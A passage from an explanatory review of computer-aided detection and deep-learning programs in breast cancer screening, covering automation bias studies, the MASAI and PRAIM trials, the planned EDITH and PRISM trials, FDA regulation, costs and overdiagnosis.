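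Dutch researchers had more success with a different kind of on-request prompt. Readers could query a spot on a digital mammogram to see the program's mark and score for it, while its other marks stayed hidden. They judged masses more accurately this way than with ordinary prompts, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. The system helps readers judge lesions they have noticed but are unsure about, which ordinary prompts do badly, but it cannot help with spots they never query.

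The look of a prompt also affects how readers use it. Muralidhar and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which solid marks disrupted radiologists' search, while subtle ones were useful. Readers of the British films from 1996 were more likely to recall healthy women whose false prompts were larger. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tried replacing marks with a written message beside the mammogram, partly because a mark covers some of the tissue.

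Prompts can also affect how readers judge what they find. In an experiment from Kunar's laboratory, reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the program put its prompt in the wrong place. As the title indicates, stressing that the program could be wrong helped people find cancers.

The order of reading remains an open question with newer programs. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports that CAD drew readers of bowel scans to polyps sooner but made them spend longer on each scan. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, published in 2026, raises the question of whether showing a program's findings from the start changes how radiologists search chest X-rays.

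### Why laboratory gains shrink in the clinic

Most of these experiments used sets in which a quarter to a half of the cases were cancers. In Florence, the program marked 15 cancers and 73 normal cases, so a marked case had a 17% chance of being a cancer. Among 900 cleared women in a clinic, a marked case has about a 1 in 750 chance. Readers therefore have more reason to believe prompts in the laboratory, where a marked case is more than 100 times as likely to be a cancer.

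A false alarm in a laboratory study also has no consequences, because no woman comes back for tests. The radiologists in Nishikawa's study recalled 76 of the 234 normal cases (32%) without CAD and 85 (36%) with it, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Both rates are more than three times the usual American recall rate.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured how much the rarity of cancer alone might affect its detection. They inserted 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, which raised the share of cancers to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

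The cases carried CAD marks, so the software did not prevent these misses, though the experiment could not show how many there would have been without it. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways. They thought people naturally become more reluctant to report something they rarely see. Willis (2012) found a similar shift among junior doctors reading X-rays, and attributed it to the doctors adjusting their threshold based on their previous cases.

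David Gur's group called the difference between reading in the clinic and reading in the laboratory the "laboratory" effect. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms that they had originally judged in the clinic, mixed with others they had never seen. They performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. Evans's radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, which seems to contradict this result, but they also raised somewhat fewer false alarms there (20% against 27%, not a significant difference), so they may have been more reluctant to flag mammograms without being less accurate overall.

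If radiologists read below their usual standard in a laboratory, an aid has more room to improve their results, but Gur's comparison did not measure whether this happens with CAD. Ciatto and colleagues pointed out a bias in the opposite direction, since readers who know they are taking a test are more alert and leave fewer missed cancers for the software to catch. The main evidence that laboratories exaggerate CAD's benefit is that gains of about 10% in sensitivity did not appear in the large studies of everyday practice.

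### Experts working with modern AI

Newer systems often give a verdict or a probability as well as a location. This deals with one weakness of the old prompts, but a wrong output can more easily sway a reader who would have been right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings on the standard American scale of suspicion. They said the ratings came from an AI, but they had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

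| Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The experiment compared correct advice with wrong advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without any. But even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong.

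Experts can also give good advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists an AI's probabilities for chest X-rays did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image. A radiologist who makes both mistakes can ignore a correct warning in one case and become overconfident in another when the AI seems to confirm what they already think.

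The same problem arises when doctors use language models for diagnosis. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, gave 20 doctors 302 difficult cases from a medical journal. Doctors who used a Google model included the right diagnosis in their list of ten in 52% of cases, compared with 44% for doctors using search engines and other ordinary resources. The model alone did so in 59%, so the doctors who used it would have done better by copying its list.

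Assistance also helped in a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. The 92 doctors in the trial described how they would manage a series of patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those using conventional resources and took about two minutes longer per case. Here the doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as the model alone.

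These studies mostly used good advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues deliberately put errors into the advice for three of six cases. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received the flawed advice scored 73% on diagnosis, while those who received advice without errors scored 85%. Training did not stop doctors from accepting wrong answers, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the problem.

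The models in these trials are now far behind the best available. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. Radiologists in Evans's study missed more cancers when cancers were rare, and a doctor checking an AI that is nearly always right is also looking for something rare.

Doctors may also lose some of the skill they need for that checking. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to find polyps, which are growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres adopted it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, the kind of polyp most likely to become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after.

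The fall of six percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational, and changes in the patients or the workload could have contributed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less attentive on days when the AI was off.

Either explanation would complicate a trial that compared the same doctors with and without AI after they had grown used to it. If their unaided performance had dropped from 28% to 22% and AI brought it back to 28%, the trial would show a six-point gain from AI, although patients would be no better off than before the centre started using it.

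## Deep-learning readers in breast screening trials

Deep-learning programs, which learn from images what cancer looks like, reached breast screening around 2020. Large studies in Sweden and Germany have since found that radiologists using them detect more cancers, with few or no extra false alarms. The programs also give each woman's mammogram a score that a screening service can use to decide how many people need to read it.

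### Learned features and one score

ImageChecker's designers decided in advance what to look for, such as bright specks close together or lines radiating from a patch. A deep-learning program works out its own features with a convolutional neural network, which slides small grids of weights across the image. With a grid of three pixels by three:

output at each point = f(weighted sum of the nine pixels around it + b)

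Each grid's weights are the same at every point, so it responds to its pattern wherever the pattern occurs. After training, some grids in the first layer respond to edges and others to bright points. The second layer applies its own grids to those responses, so it detects combinations such as several lines meeting. After many layers, the network can recognise shapes that nobody described to it. Backpropagation sets the weights, as it did in the 1990s, but networks now have millions of them and need far more training examples.

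ImageChecker was trained on several hundred cancers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German program, Vara MG, trained on more than 2 million images. Radiologists had drawn outlines on over 200,000 of them. The program scores each image, then combines the scores, including those of any earlier mammograms, into one number between 0 and 1. ImageChecker did not use earlier films.

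Vara MG's makers set two cut-offs. The program tags about 60% of examinations as normal, selects the most suspicious 1.5% for an alert called the safety net, and leaves the rest unlabelled. The radiologist reads the mammogram first. The alert appears only if the radiologist has judged the mammogram normal, and it marks the suspicious area.

This makes alerts rare. Among 260,739 women in the German study, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, or one for every 117 women, while ImageChecker put about two false marks on each woman's films. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer. At least one in 11 alerts was correct, compared with roughly one in 2,100 of ImageChecker's marks on films a radiologist had cleared. The German ratio is about the same as in the enriched laboratory test by Nishikawa and colleagues.

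### The MASAI trial

Kristina Lång of Lund University in Sweden began with the same kind of evidence that R2 had used. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues used a program to assign scores from 1 to 10 to the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Two radiologists then judged which cancers had been visible and whether the program had located them correctly. R2 had largely stopped at that point, but Lång went on to lead a randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI).

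Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest risk. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. According to Lund University, the program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

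The researchers published the results in stages. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the program and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. An analysis of the cancers found among all the women followed in 2025. The newest paper, which reports the interval cancers, is by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and appeared in the *Lancet* on 31 January 2026. Together they give this picture:

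| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
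| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the program did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29%. They recalled 83 more women, or about one extra recall for each extra cancer, compared with 19 in the Plano study of ImageChecker. In CADET II, one reader with CAD had only matched the cancer detection of two readers, and had recalled more women.

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, because a screening method that misses fewer cancers should leave fewer to appear before the next round. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if its rate was no more than 20% above that of the old one. The ratio of the new rate to the old was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the new procedure met the standard, with the upper end of the interval just below the limit of 1.20.

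The result does not show that the program prevents interval cancers. A press text on ecancer says that AI-supported screening reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%, but this is a difference of 11 women, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The press text also says that women screened with AI were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancer. Gommers and colleagues counted fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 against 48) and fewer of the faster-growing types (43 against 59), but they presented these counts descriptively and did not claim statistical significance.

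The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it came from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93) = 78.4%, and it would have kept about two thirds of the 6.7-point gain.

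MASAI also cannot show which part of the procedure produced the gain. It may have come from the marks or from having two people read the riskiest tenth of exams. Sorting might help by itself because it puts the likely cancers in one small group, and Evans and colleagues found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare.

### PRAIM

The German study, PRAIM, was larger and closer to ordinary practice, but the researchers did not assign women to groups. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read the mammograms of 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each examination, as is usual in Germany, and each could choose between Vara MG's viewer and the ordinary one every time. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two used Vara MG.

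Some radiologists read all the examinations tagged normal in Vara MG, where they could go through them quickly, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. They switched because the new viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because discussing a case with colleagues was easier if everyone had used the same software. These nonrandom choices left the control group with more of the suspicious examinations, and therefore more cancers to find. The researchers learned of the habit from feedback sessions during the study and had to change their analysis plan.

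To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated e, the chance that an examination was read with AI, given which radiologists read it and whether the program had tagged it normal. They then weighted the examinations:

weight = 1 − e if read with AI, or e if read without

Suppose that two radiologists read 90 of 100 normal-tagged examinations with AI and ten without. Each of the 90 counts for 0.1 and each of the ten for 0.9, so both sides add up to nine. The method compares like with like, and gives the most influence to radiologists who often used both viewers. The correction changes the results a good deal:

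| Per 1,000 women | With AI, uncorrected | Without AI, uncorrected | With AI, corrected | Without AI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| DCIS | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before correction, screening with AI found 8% more cancers and led to 16% more recalls than screening without it. After correction, it found 17.6% more cancers (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8) and led to 2.5% fewer recalls, though the difference in recalls was small enough to be chance. Radiologists who used the program most presumably also recalled the most women.

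The correction is defensible. The researchers got similar answers with several other methods, and a placebo analysis, where there was no real AI effect, showed almost none (0.8%). But the method can correct only for what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist saw something worrying on the screen and moved to the other viewer to look more closely, the cancer would count for the control group, and the study would understate the benefit. Other habits could make the study overstate it. MASAI's randomisation avoids these biases, so it is better evidence that the program helps. PRAIM shows a similar gain across many radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers.

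Radiologists see the "normal" tag before they read an examination. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may reduce recalls of healthy women through automation bias. It might also make radiologists less likely to find a cancer. Among examinations that the program had tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with AI and 25 in 107,164 without. At the rate without AI, the AI group would have found about 36. The difference is on the edge of what chance could produce, and the same selective switching could explain some of it. Even if the tag did make radiologists miss 16 cancers, the alerts led them to find 204.

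Radiologists also spent less time on the tagged examinations, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for those with no tag and 99 for those with an alert. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and the program would still have found 17% more cancers. Laboratories did something similar with Pap smears from 1998, when AutoPap could file up to a quarter of slides unread. The mammogram calculation is based on the cancers known so far, and only follow-up can show how many more the tagged examinations contained.

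### Other roles for a program

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, two radiologists and a program read each mammogram independently, so the researchers could compare any combination of readers. Eisemann and colleagues report that the program and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0 to 9) and recalled 4% fewer women. CADET II had also tested replacing a reader, but deep learning did better than ImageChecker had. The program could not recall anyone by itself; according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, examinations above a set score went to a meeting of radiologists, who decided. The old CAD procedure had no such arbitration.

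The same study found that two radiologists plus the program did better than two radiologists alone. A separate study by Ng and colleagues also used a program as a third reader and found additional cancers, most of them aggressive. Using a program as a third reader finds more cancers but does not save reading time.

None of these arrangements matches the usual American one, in which a single radiologist reads with a program's help. The closest evidence comes from AI-STREAM, a South Korean study published in 2025, in which breast radiologists judged the mammograms of 24,543 women both with and without a program's help. They found 140 cancers with it and 123 without, an increase of 14%, and recalled about the same number of women. The study has the same weakness as the one in Plano, because it compared two judgements of the same mammograms by radiologists who knew they would later see the program's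 results.

| Program's role | Study | Comparison | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts for one or two readers, and marks findings | MASAI | Two readers | +29% | +8%, may be chance |
| Tags normal examinations, and alerts after a possible miss | PRAIM | Two readers | +18% | −2.5%, may be chance |
| Replaces one of two readers | ScreenTrustCAD | Two readers | +4% | −4% |
| Prompts a single reader | AI-STREAM | One reader | +14% | About the same |

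The studies differ in country, software and design, so the table does not rank the roles.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google program as a replacement for a human reader on 115,973 past mammography examinations from five British NHS services, with 39 months of follow-up. The program alone had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). The often-quoted rise from 7.54 to 9.33 cancers detected per 1,000 women appears to come from this comparison with a single reader, since the two sensitivities have the same ratio. When the researchers simulated using the program as the second reader, detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%.

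Researchers then ran the program at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the cut-off score. A service that had used the program with the old cut-off would have had a different balance of detected cancers and false alarms from the published one.

The latest randomised result concerns another use of AI, choosing which women should have a further test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, which appeared in the *Lancet* on 30 November 2026. Software called AISmartDensity selected women whose mammograms were negative but whose images suggested a high risk of cancer, and the trial compared magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) with no MRI in 1,315 of them.

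Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women offered MRI had an "early detection failure", against 26.1 per 1,000 without MRI. The term covers interval cancers, invasive cancers over 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. If the groups were about equal in size, about three women offered MRI had such a cancer, against 17 without it, so the fivefold difference is imprecise but too large to be due to chance alone. MRI can find some cancers that do not show on a mammogram. It prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women in an earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, which chose women by breast density alone, and 19.4 in the Swedish trial, though those women were selected for their high risk.

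### The British and American trials

Britain's trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), began recruiting in November 2026. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that it started in Cambridgeshire and will spread to 30 sites. One of its leaders is Fiona Gilbert, who ran CADET II. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women and assigns whole clinic days at random to one of three procedures:

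- **Two human readers**, the present practice.
- **One human reader, then a program**, which looks for cancers that the person may have missed.
- **A program first, then people.** One expert reads the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, knowing the program's verdict. Those with a very high score always go to arbitration.

Each centre gets one approved program, chosen at random, and uses all three procedures. The first two procedures allow a far larger test of CADET II's question. At the NHS's usual rate of about eight cancers per 1,000 women, each group would include roughly 1,760 cancers, compared with 227 in all of CADET II. The researchers will count one more cancer detected per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain and will accept at most two more recalls per 1,000. ImageChecker would have exceeded that recall limit, since it added five per 1,000.

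The first analysis will cover the numbers of cancers found and women recalled. Results on interval cancers will come later, because British women are screened every three years. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

The American trial, the Pragmatic Randomized Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Screening Mammography (PRISM), will randomly assign about 400,000 mammograms at six medical centres to reading with or without Transpara, the program used in MASAI. Nobody ran such a trial for CAD. A radiologist will read every mammogram and make the decision, so the program's role is to prompt. One of the trial's two leaders is Joann Elmore, who called the Pittsburgh results on CAD disappointing in 2004. In UCLA Radiology's *UCLA leads $16 million PRISM trial testing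 the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), Hannah Milch, a radiologist on the trial, gives the history of CAD as the reason for it. She says the promise in the experiments behind FDA approval and insurance coverage "did not translate to real-world practice."

PRISM started in October 2025 and should have its main results in March 2028, according to its registry entry, copied in AI Analytics' *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*. At five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, each half of the trial would include about 1,000 cancers. With that many, the trial would almost certainly detect a 20% gain in cancers detected, but a 10% gain would reach statistical significance only slightly more than half the time. Interval cancers, which the researchers will trace through cancer registries, are rarer and will be harder to compare.

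Hospitals are already adopting AI tools before the result is known. One American academic centre installed Transpara in March 2024 for ten breast radiologists, none of whom had used such a tool before, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*. The radiologists treat its output as advice.

### A lower device class

American makers of these programs have an easier route to market than R2 did. In January 2020, FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* moved software that directs a doctor's attention to possible breast cancers from class III, the strictest, to class II. The order also covered programs for breast ultrasound, lung nodules and tooth decay. A company must now file a premarket notification showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

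In exchange, 21 CFR 892.2070 sets special controls. The maker must describe the algorithm, its inputs and outputs, and its limitations, and must submit tests showing that the device improves readers' performance in the intended population. AGORA's *21 CFR § 892.2070 ("Medical image analyzer")* summarises this as a meaningful improvement in detection. The regulation, as given in FindLaw's *Medical image analyzer*, also requires the label to report test results by factors such as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment, and to warn of situations in which the device may fail.

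A company can meet the requirement with a laboratory reader study, even though the gains found in such studies shrank or disappeared when clinics used CAD. One commenter on the 2020 order asked the FDA to require data from clinics after sale where necessary, and to compare those data with the test results. The regulation's special controls cover labelling and testing before sale, but do not require data from clinics after sale.

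The regulation also limits the program's role. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, the FDA wrote that a device in this class is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist" or to be used for triage. This route covers prompting, so a maker could not use it to sell the sorting procedure in MASAI or the reader replacement in ScreenTrustCAD. A later order, described in Carey's *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*, put programs that also characterise lesions into class II.

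Using AI to sort mammograms would do little to reduce radiologists' workload in the United States. The 44% cut in readings in the MASAI trial came almost entirely from dropping second readings, and most American mammograms get only one. An American clinic could match that cut only if radiologists left some mammograms unread.

### Who pays

Medicare stopped paying a separate fee for CAD in 2017, and since then clinics have received no extra payment under the billing codes for using a deep-learning program to prompt their radiologists. Milch talked in 2026 about testing the technology "before insurance potentially covers it".

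Some American clinics charge women instead. RadNet, a large chain of imaging centres, introduced an optional AI reading for $40, about what patients had paid for PAPNET. Researchers connected with the company reported the results at the Radiological Society of North America's meeting at the end of 2024. Of 747,604 women screened at ten practices in a year, 36% had paid for the AI reading. Radiologists found cancer 43% more often in the women who paid than in those who didn't.

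The researchers attributed only about half of that difference to the program, and the rest to higher-risk women being more willing to pay. That split depends on how well they measured risk, since the women were not randomly assigned. The women who paid were also recalled more often. If the program finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women, as in PRAIM, a price of $40 a woman comes to $40,000 per extra cancer, close to Kerlikowske's figures for CAD and the Sydney result for PAPNET. A clinic that sells the reading also has a reason to stay out of a trial that would withhold it from half of its customers.

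In Europe, the same public programme pays for the software and saves the reading time. In the MASAI trial, AI saved about 0.9 readings per woman. That saving is worth roughly £1 per woman at the reading time and staff cost that Guerriero and colleagues used for Britain in 2011. Software that costs more would have to justify the extra cost by finding cancers earlier. The EDITH trial will measure the costs of its three procedures.

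### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Randomisation in the MASAI trial should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but over the screening round doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Compared with the control group, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer found afterwards. Allowing for chance, the excess of 65 could be anywhere from about ten to 120. The control group's next screen will find some of these extra cancers, and the rest may be overdiagnosed.

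*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that most of MASAI's additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Early detection should find small cancers that have not spread, but harmless cancers would look the same. Overdiagnosis is a greater worry in PRAIM, because DCIS rose by 68% and accounted for more than half of the corrected gain, while the 8% rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The large American study of CAD in 2015 had also found a clear difference only in DCIS. Eisemann and colleagues reply that finding DCIS early may prevent later invasive cancers, but that it will take two or three years of follow-up to tell. If the extra cancers were harmful ones caught early, the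 next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

A second objection is that each trial tested one company's product. MASAI used Transpara in one Swedish programme, and its result may not apply to other programs, or even to later versions of Transpara. During PRAIM, Vara MG was updated ten times, with changes to the AI models in three of those updates, and some of the study's authors worked for the company. Performance also depends on local settings. In a British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each of two centres to choose a cut-off suited to that centre's recall rate. It said it would do the same before any real installation. EDITH is less open to this objection than a single-product trial because it allocates several programs among its centres and will later compare them on the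 same mammograms.

MASAI's radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced, so the result may not hold for less experienced readers, who might gain more from good prompts or might follow wrong ones more readily, as the least experienced radiologists did in Dratsch's experiment. PRAIM excluded nobody for lack of experience, but Eisemann and colleagues did not report results by experience. The country probably matters as much as the reader. Swedish radiologists recalled about 2% of women, and American ones recall around 9%, so AI software in the United States has fewer missed cancers to point out and more false alarms that it might help to remove.

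No trial has yet shown that deep-learning readers prevent deaths, and neither EDITH nor PRISM lists deaths among its main outcomes. A rough calculation shows why. According to University of Cambridge figures cited by Zhang, the British programme prevents about 1,300 deaths a year among 2.1 million women screened. If better reading increased that benefit by a tenth, it would prevent one more death for every 16,000 women screened. Each of EDITH's groups of 220,000 women would then have about 14 fewer deaths than the control group, spread over many years, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

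Interval cancers are the usual substitute, because they tend to grow faster and women find many of them only when symptoms appear. Milch calls their rate one of the best available measures of how well screening works. On that measure, MASAI's procedure did at least nearly as well as two radiologists, with 82 interval cancers compared with 93 for the radiologists.
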